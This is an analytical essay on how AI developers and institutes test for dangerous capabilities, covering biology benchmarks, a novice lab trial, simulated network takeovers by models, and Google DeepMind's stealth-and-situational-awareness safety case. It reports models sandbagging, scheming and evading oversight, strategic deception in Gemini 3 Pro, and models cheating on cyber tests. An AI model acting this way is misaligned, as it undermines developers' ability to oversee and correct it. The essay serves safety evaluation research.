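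Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such tests. Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3 Pro, then its new model, multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. The questions cover the type of information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping somebody cause harm. The company assumes that a lower score is an indirect signal that a model is less likely to be able to give such help.

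### What low and high scores imply

If this is right, a model without the information can't help an attacker, so a low score is a reason to worry less. A high score means only that the evaluator can no longer argue that the model is safe because it knows too little. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since the model may lack something else the attacker needs.

If the knowledge tested were strictly necessary, a low score would support a firmer conclusion than "less likely", but Google DeepMind has good reason to be cautious. The questions are only a sample, so a model could get most of them wrong and still contain the information a particular attacker needs. An attacker who already knows the biology could also use a model without that knowledge for other work, such as planning. And calling a *type* of information necessary doesn't establish how much of it a model must have.

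Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, with a notable gain in the part on molecular cloning. Google DeepMind found no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Under the necessity claim, the LAB-Bench gain removes some reassurance but doesn't show that the model is more dangerous. The VCT result is reassuring only if the earlier score was already low.

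Google DeepMind concluded from other evidence that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical capability level. The model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model found that it mostly saved time. If this is correct, Gemini 3 Pro is limited less by its knowledge than by its ability to turn that knowledge into complete, usable instructions, and this ability would be a candidate for the gating capability. However, outsiders can't easily check the evidence. In *Gemini 3*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the multiple-choice scores went up but the other results are qualitative, so readers can't tell whether those improved too.

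### Tests that current models pass

OpenAI sets required scores. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four tests for the "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (which people usually acquire through practice).

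| Test | Required score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting of well-known protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. How refusals are counted can change the result of the tacit knowledge test, where they make up the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. Astra would score about 86 percent by that method, still above the required 80. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would conclude that Astra lacks the capability, and might then clear it only because it refused to answer.

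Astra fell short on one of the four tests. If each test measured a necessary capability and the required scores were right, one shortfall would clear the model. As a precaution, OpenAI still treats Astra as High, so it isn't using the scores as strict requirements.

Three of the required scores are set at the 80th percentile of human experts, not derived from any observed harm. About four in five experts therefore score below the requirement, though many of them could presumably still help a novice in a laboratory. The 36 experts who took the virology test averaged 22.1 percent, so a model that scored 25 percent would beat the average expert but still fall below the required score.

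OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, since models may have reached the score ceiling on them. But retiring a test doesn't make the capability it measures any less necessary. A small or specialised model might still fail the test, and that failure could be informative.

For its next level, "Critical", OpenAI added three tests of biological prediction and kept an older one. A model reaches this level if it can help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people. Astra missed the required score on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. These tests can still distinguish between models. On one, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, against a required 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges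 that the required scores for the new tests were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic also relies on what its models can't do. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. These weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace "scarce human expertise".

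This is a better way to look for a gating capability than listing what the models know, since most of them know it. The weaknesses may also lie outside biology, where a virology test would not detect them. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 weaker than its largest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, summarises the explanation as unproductive checking of its own work and poor judgement about the scope of a task, although the model looked marginally better than Claude Mythos 5 on virology.

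Anthropic may be moving away from yes-or-no conditions. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. Less is public about Google's 2026 models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for publishing only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached no alert thresholds beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had reached.

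### When no case has the outcome

All these arguments depend on claims about what a harm requires, and an evaluator who hasn't observed the harm can't test those claims by comparing models. If none of the 20 models on the panel had succeeded, cells a and c would be empty for every capability.

| Capability | a | b | c | d | Consistency | Negative predictive value | RoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
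| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0/0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0/0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Necessity consistency is now undefined, but the other two scores can still be calculated for C, and both look good. C's negative predictive value is perfect because all 12 models without C were harmless. But all eight models with C were harmless too, so *lacking* C also has a perfect negative predictive value. C's RoN of 0.60 would meet the cut-offs that Schneider and Duşa use, but it is now just the share of models that lack C. The software might report these scores without any warning.

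Because no model in this panel succeeds, it is true that no model succeeds without C, but also that no model succeeds with C. The panel can't contain a counterexample to the claim that C is necessary, so the absence of one is no evidence for the claim. A test of independence gives the same answer, because the probability of finding no counterexamples would be 1 even if C were unrelated to success.

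When a harm has not been observed, evaluators have to rely on threat modelling, in which experts work out how the harm could happen and what each step would take. Google DeepMind used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists to model biological and chemical threats. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. By contrast, it could study more than ten real cyber attacks.

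Threat modelling can still give good reasons to believe a necessity claim. For example, we can know without testing a panel of models that a person who can't tell one chemical from another will struggle in a laboratory. But experts may overlook a substitute for the supposedly necessary knowledge, such as a video, a colleague or a second model. They may also misjudge which steps are hard, though researchers can check those judgments without building a weapon.

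### A laboratory trial with novices

When a harm has not been observed, researchers can measure a proxy outcome, a less dangerous, observable result that resembles part of the harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

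Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no technical guidance. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Hong and colleagues chose them for their high scores on biology tests, including the VCT.

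The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. People with models also got further through the tasks on average, and were ahead at 21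 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Google DeepMind had considered early results from what was probably the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and the models in it included an earlier Gemini.

The results are also a warning about relying on expert judgement. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, and especially the benefit of the models. But growing cells in a dish was easier than expected. It was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. An evaluator who had listed a mentor, or a model that could replace one, as necessary for this task would have been wrong.

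### Whether novices needed the models

The trial gives actual counts for the four cells, with access to models as the condition. The last column corrects for how common the outcome is, using De Souter and Baumgartner's method, so an unrelated condition should score 0.5.

| Outcome | a: success without models | b: failure without models | c: success with models | d: failure with models | Consistency | Negative predictive value | Adjusted value |
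|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All core tasks | 5 | 71 | 4 | 73 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Cell culture only | 42 | 34 | 53 | 24 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Access to models was clearly not necessary for either outcome, since the five people in cell a completed the core tasks with only the internet. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools, but even if all four were among the five, one counterexample would remain. The negative predictive value of 0.93 means that 93 percent of the people without models failed, but 95 percent of those with models failed too, and the adjusted value shows no connection. The high value is therefore not evidence that lacking a model keeps novices harmless.

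This doesn't make the models safe, because a model can make an outcome more common without being necessary for it. Models may have done this for cell culture, where 69 percent of people with access succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without (p = 0.059, just short of significance). Google DeepMind defines its critical level for these weapons by the additional harm a model would cause, so a developer should care about this difference even if novices can sometimes succeed on their own.

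### Whether the models needed the knowledge

Google DeepMind claimed that a model needs certain knowledge to help a person, not that the person needs the model. To test this, an evaluator would have to compare models that have the knowledge with models that lack it and see which ones helped.

The trial can't provide this comparison, because Hong and colleagues selected every model for its strong results on biology tests. The knowledge is as universal among the models supplied as capability A is on the panel of 20. If the models did help with cell culture, they had the knowledge each time, but they could also write fluent English each time. The trial didn't establish that the models helped with the core tasks, so cells a and c may be empty again.

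Some participants used the models much more than others, but they weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence about the models' knowledge, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that text may be a poor way to teach manual skills. Despite their high test scores, the models also often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and the people who used them ordered the right materials about as often as the internet group did.

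A better trial would add a group whose model lacks the biology knowledge but is otherwise just as good. If that group did as well as the full-model group, and both did better than the internet group, the knowledge would not be necessary for helping novices. If only the full model helped, that would be evidence for Google DeepMind's claim.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that access to models would raise success on the core tasks from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but the internet group's success rate was only 6.6 percent. Starting from that rate, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling, or more than 1,000 novices for three groups. A trial of cell culture alone would need fewer people because success is more common, but cell culture is only one part of the work. Completing all the core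 tasks would still fall short of making a weapon, because the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants practised the steps as separate tasks without combining them into one project.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools may help novices more. When a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

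## Simulated network attacks: finding the capability that separates success from failure

Evaluators can let models attack computer networks built only for testing, whereas nobody can safely let a model try to build a biological weapon. Some of these attacks succeed, so evaluators can check which capabilities the successful models had and whether the failing models lacked them.

### Single skills and whole attacks

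Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of security challenges. It designed them by studying representative cyber attacks and identifying the skills they require, such as researching a target, building tools and staying hidden. One set has 50 challenges, each about a single difficult task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The other set has 13 harder challenges that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had passed its alert threshold for cyber attacks, a sign that a critical level may be near, but had not reached that level.

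A model that has most of the individual skills but can't complete an attack belongs in cell d. It shows that the skills aren't enough for an attack, but it doesn't contradict the claim that they're necessary. The model may lack the ability to combine them. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark report from the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix errors they caused.

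Models may also fail at the whole attack because they are unreliable at each stage. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if one attempt succeeds. Suppose a model gets through each of four stages one time in ten. With 200 attempts at each stage, it would almost certainly solve all four separately. But it would get through all four in a row only once in 10,000 attempts, so 200 attempts at the whole attack would have about a 2 percent chance of producing even one success. The counting rule hides the model's unreliability at each stage, so its failure at the whole attack could be mistaken for the lack of a special ability to combine skills.

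Google DeepMind has retired its other cyber tests because they "add little signal" on top of this benchmark. A test might add little because nearly every model passes it, which would make the skill it measures as uninformative as capability A on the panel of 20. Or it might rank the models in the same order as the benchmark, in which case the skill varies between models, but an evaluator can't separate its effect from that of the other skills.

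### A network that some models can take over

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

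AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete takeover. More followed in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and in a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
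|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, four publicly released models with private weights had completed the simulated network attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

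Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs in April, and its three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did. Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about 15. We would expect these averages if there were an obstacle near the middle of the attack and runs that got past it usually finished. But an average of 18 could also come from some runs that stopped at step 8 and others at step 28, so an evaluator needs to know where each run stopped to find the obstacle.

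### The steps where runs stop

Suppose a simulated attack has five stages that a model must complete in order, and five of 20 runs finish. In the table, completing each stage is a condition for finishing.

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Runs that stop there | Stop rate | Coverage | RoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 56% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
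| 4 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 1 |

Every stage is necessary, since no run can finish without it. Stage 1 is trivial because every run completes it. However, RoN can't identify the stage that matters most. Both RoN and coverage rise from each stage to the next because a run that completes a later stage must have completed all the earlier ones. RoN reaches 1 at the last stage only because completing that stage means finishing the run. The stop rate, the share of runs reaching a stage that get no further, points to stage 3.

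In real tests, the early steps of an attack can reveal little about a model's overall ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. An evaluator who looked only at the first seven steps would have ranked it among the strongest attackers.

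A high stop rate shows where models tend to stop, but it doesn't by itself identify the capability they lack. AISI says the step data can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for that step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The token limit can also end a run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens.

Even so, knowing where a run stopped can prevent a wrong conclusion. AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

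Stop rates for the late stages are less reliable because few runs get that far, and those that do may be unusually good or lucky. Only a quarter of the runs that reached stage 4 stopped there, but most of the ten that stopped at stage 3 might also have failed at stage 4.

The steps are also necessary only because of how evaluators designed the network. The Last Ones has one intended path, whereas a real network may have several. Even in tests, models sometimes find unintended routes. Gemini 3 Pro used a shortcut on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved, although Google DeepMind's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. In a July 2026 blog post, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A run that skips a step and still finishes is a counterexample in cell a, so the evaluator must read the run's record and decide whether an attacker could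 take the same route outside the test.

### Models or runs as cases

In most of the earlier examples, each model was one case, which requires a rule for when a model has succeeded. Ten attempts are too few to classify a model reliably. Kimi K3 counts as successful because of a single run, while Opus 4.6 counts as a failure although it got about as far on average. A model that completes the network one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. If Opus 4.6 is such a model and lacks the capability under study, the evaluator has put a counterexample in cell b, where it counts as support.

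Treating each run as a case avoids the rule and gives ten times as many cases, but ten runs of one model share the same skills. Suppose one model has a certain skill and completes six of ten runs, while another model lacks the skill and completes none. If the 20 runs were independent, the probability that all six successes would come from the model with the skill by chance would be 0.005. But the same figure would apply to every other difference between the two models, including their developers and training data. The runs provide only two cases for judging whether the skill matters, and an unrelated skill that only one model had would belong to the successful model half the time.

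Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent cases such data are worth:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. With 20 models and ten runs each, n is 200. If ρ is 0.5, the runs count as about 36 independent cases. If every run of a model ends the same way, ρ is 1 and the runs count as 20 cases, one per model.

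AISI accounts for this kind of structure when it estimates the length of task a model can complete. It repeatedly resamples the tasks and the runs within each task to measure how uncertain one model's estimate is. To test whether a *capability* matters, an evaluator would have to resample at the level of models. The simplest method is to shuffle the capability labels among the models, keeping each model's runs together, and count how often the shuffled labels separate success from failure as well as the real ones do.

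Models aren't fully independent either. The two versions of Mythos Preview in the table are closely related, so counting both would give their shared traits extra weight. Their scores of three and six out of ten also don't clearly differ. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 37 percent of the time.

### Strong models are strong at most things

Capabilities tend to improve together, and this remains a problem even with many independent models. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in another.

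Researchers also use factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on a broader collection of benchmarks. The main component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. A much smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise, distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the others because they were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

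*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, rather than the single factor found in some other studies. These factors were still correlated with each other, and comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Some of the agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) proposes measuring this effect by removing the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, then repeating the factor analysis on what is left. The drop in the main factor's share shows how much of the apparent general ability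 comes from newer models being better.

A common factor can make unrelated skills pass the necessity test. Suppose that the panel of 20 consists of six strong models, five of which complete an attack, and 14 weak ones, which all fail. Each strong model has a 90 percent chance of having any given skill, and each weak one has a 10 percent chance. A skill with no connection to the attack would then be present in all five successful models 59 percent of the time, so about 12 of 20 such skills would get a perfect consistency score. The RoN of such a skill would average 0.85, slightly higher than capability C's on the original panel. The earlier calculation, which made C's perfect score look so unlikely to be chance, assumed that all 20 models were equally likely to succeed.

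Comparing only models of similar general ability would leave the evaluator with very little evidence, because there are just six strong models here and only one of them failed. Statistically adjusting the scores for general ability may remove the capability the evaluator is looking for if the attack depends on something that is a large part of general ability, such as carrying out long plans.

Epoch AI's essay describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do everything. If general ability is what limits attacks, there may be no separate gating capability, and an evaluator would get as good a warning from a general index as from any cyber test. If skills require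 separate work, a developer could perhaps leave one out and keep the rest. Epoch AI says that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one.

### Comparing runs of the same model

Comparing a model's successful runs with its failed ones holds general strength constant. In April, Mythos Preview finished three runs and failed seven, and the model did not change between runs.

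For that reason, though, this comparison can't show that a stable capability is necessary. Mythos Preview has the same stable capabilities in all ten runs, so each of them is as universal as A. The model's actions do vary between runs. Perhaps it detected a failed action and tried another route in all three successful runs and in none of the others. If that behaviour were unrelated to success, the chance of it occurring in exactly those three runs would be one in 120. If two of the failed runs had also shown it, the chance of it occurring in all three successful runs would rise to one in 12.

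Longer runs also give a model more opportunities to show any given behavior. A run that reaches step 32 will probably include more recoveries from errors than one that ends at step 15, even if recoveries don't help. The evaluator should therefore count only what happened before the step where the failed runs stopped.

### Removing something and retesting

Experiments on a single model can provide stronger evidence, because the evaluator decides which runs have the capability. Suppose a model completes six of ten runs with a certain tool and none of ten without it. The chance of this result if the tool made no difference is again 0.005. Here, the low probability is evidence that the tool itself made the difference, because nothing else differs between the two groups.

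Ten runs per group are enough only if the model often succeeds. For a model that normally completes three of ten, a drop to zero would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. With 20 runs per group, a drop from six completions to none would happen by chance 1 percent of the time. According to AISI, a full run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 40 runs at that price would cost about $3,400, which isn't the main obstacle for a government institute or a large developer.

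AISI has published something close to such an experiment, though for another purpose. It normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI lifted the limit. GPT-5.5 therefore needed a larger budget to solve that task reliably. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time within the limit, so models in general don't need the larger budget. A removal experiment on one model shows what that model depends on, but a different model may manage without it.

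Removing a skill, rather than a tool or tokens, can accidentally damage the model's other abilities. To help detect this, the evaluator can remove an unrelated skill of similar size from a second copy of the model. If both copies fail, the cause is probably general damage. If only the copy without the suspected skill fails, that skill probably matters to that model.

### Supplying the missing step

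An evaluator can also help the model past the step where it stalls. GLM-5.2 stopped making progress around step 11, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a cyber skill or the ability to keep planning. If an evaluator completes the difficult step for the model and it then continues almost to the end, it probably lacked a skill specific to that step. If it soon stalls again on steps it can do in isolation, its weakness is probably planning.

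Other results already suggest that isolated skills don't fully explain the difference. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on The Last Ones it completed an average of 11 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has so few networks. GLM-5.2 might also lack a skill that the narrow tasks don't cover.

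Helping a model past a difficult step also changes other things. A run that restarts at step 12 has used fewer tokens and has a shorter history to track. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison group that restarts just before the difficult step, with the same budget and summary of earlier work but without the solution.

Every run on The Last Ones includes help of this kind, because the model starts with access to the network. The results therefore can't show whether breaking in is what stops models from carrying out attacks on their own. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) combines 15 real web applications with eight simulated company networks, and a model has to find a way in from outside before it can move between machines. The six systems tested completed "a non-trivial fraction" of the tasks.

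Attackers can also do the steps that a model can't. If a model stalls at something that a human expert could do in an hour, the missing skill limits what the model can do alone, but an expert could do that step and use the model for everything else.

### Models with uneven profiles

Testing a model that is strong in most respects but weak in one gives an evaluator some of the benefits of a removal experiment without damaging a model. Such models can be easy to miss in general rankings. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its capabilities index despite being very capable in its own field.

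UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 didn't produce a complete attack for any of them, while the most capable models managed 20 on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once, which suggests that this skill may not be necessary for taking over a company network.

If all four earlier successful models have the skill, its necessity consistency was 1 before anyone tested Kimi K3. Kimi K3 succeeds without the skill, so adding it lowers the consistency to 0.8, below the usual threshold. Testing only the earlier models couldn't have shown this, because the successful ones also had the skill.

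The counterexample has limits. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench when partial progress counts, so it lacks only the highest level of the skill. The Last Ones is also a weakly defended network, and attacking a better-defended one might require more skill. The case rests on one run, so an evaluator should check that the model didn't take a shortcut. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may explain the gap in exploit scores. If distillation does tend to produce uneven models, evaluators have another reason to include distilled models in their panels.

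GPT-6 Astra is uneven in a different way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp overall increase in cyber capability but almost no change in evasion, where Astra scored 52 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51. Better evasion therefore can't explain Astra's new successes. Evasion could still be holding it back, since Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. The Last Ones can't test this, because it has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI is building networks with both defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

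The necessity test examines successful attacks, and there were none against hardened targets. But an evaluator could rerun the attacks on the same targets with monitoring switched off. If Astra then succeeded, detection had probably stopped it before. If it still failed, better evasion alone would not be enough for it to succeed.

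## Situational awareness: a required capability that may become universal

Avoiding detection also matters when a model works for its own developer, for example by writing code or running AI research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could sabotage this work. Google DeepMind calls it "scheming" when a model pursues such goals covertly and strategically. As with biological weapons, developers want to rule out severe harm before it happens, so they rely on an argument about what the harm would require.

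In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns two capabilities, situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and its deployment and to use its conclusions. Stealth is its ability to act unnoticed by the people and software overseeing it.

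Google DeepMind used the same argument when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro six months later:

1. To cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm in these ways, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. The evaluator doesn't have to show that the model has good intentions, which is much harder to test. The argument also holds if the evaluator is wrong about one of the two capabilities.

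Suppose tests indicate that a model lacks enough situational awareness and enough stealth, and each result has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the model has both capabilities is 1 percent. Once every model has enough awareness, only the stealth result can rule out the combination, and the chance rises to 10 percent. The awareness result adds less assurance if both errors have the same cause. For example, a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in tests, could appear to lack both capabilities when it has both. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would have been 10 percent from the start.

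Google DeepMind has already applied this argument to Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that this could affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

### What it means to find awareness

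A model with situational awareness may still lack stealth, have no misaligned goals, or never get the opportunity to cause harm. Finding situational awareness, like finding biology knowledge, therefore removes a reason to think the model is safe but does not show that harm is likely.

How much it should change an evaluator's estimate depends on how common awareness is. If harm never occurs without awareness, Bayes' rule reduces to

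P(harm | awareness) = P(harm) / P(awareness)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of models with situational awareness would cause severe harm, and that this share stays the same as more models gain the capability.

| Share of models with awareness | Average risk across all models | Risk for a model with awareness | Risk for a model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 0 |
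| 100% | 2% | 2% | No such models |

When one model in ten has situational awareness, finding it in a particular model raises that model's estimated risk tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 percent. When every model has it, awareness is a trivially necessary condition, and finding it doesn't change the estimate. But the average model is now ten times as risky as when only one in ten had awareness, and comparing current models only with each other can't reveal this increase.

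### Results for Gemini models

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro and earlier Gemini models 11 awareness challenges. It reports results from 50 attempts for every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the challenges. It also solved one of four stealth challenges, though one passage of the company's report refers to five stealth challenges. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models.

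Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100 percent on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model was inconsistent on the other challenges, and its stealth results were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold. The model card doesn't give a total out of 11, so readers can't directly compare the result with Gemini 3 Pro's score of three.

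Google DeepMind doesn't run every test on every model. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is less capable and Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels. This is reasonable as long as the stronger model lacks a required capability, since the weaker one probably lacks it too. But if the stronger model has situational awareness, the weaker one may or may not have it, and the developer can no longer clear the weaker model without testing it separately.

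### Google's levels for misalignment

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro against two experimental critical capability levels for misalignment and judged that neither model had reached either level. A model would reach Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it had enough awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It would reach Level 2 if it might do so even while the developer monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning.

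Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, replaced this arrangement. It introduced "tracked capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. The Stealth and Situational Awareness level is defined almost the same way as the old Level 1, so Google now links much the same capabilities to less serious harm. The new version has no counterpart to Level 2. For severe harm, it relies on critical levels for a model's ability to automate or speed up AI research.

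The change loosened some parts of Google's process and tightened others. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, while one that reaches a tracked level needs only periodic assessments of the remaining risk. The framework describes alert thresholds, which are meant to give advance warning, only for critical levels. But the tracked level comes with explicit rules about which risks are acceptable, which the old misalignment levels lacked. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a later Google DeepMind model card, says the company evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash under the April version.

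Google's rules treat finding a required capability differently from finding that it is absent. A model that has reached no tracked or critical level counts as an acceptable risk. If a model has reached the new misalignment level, Google must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google must also secure the model's weights adequately.

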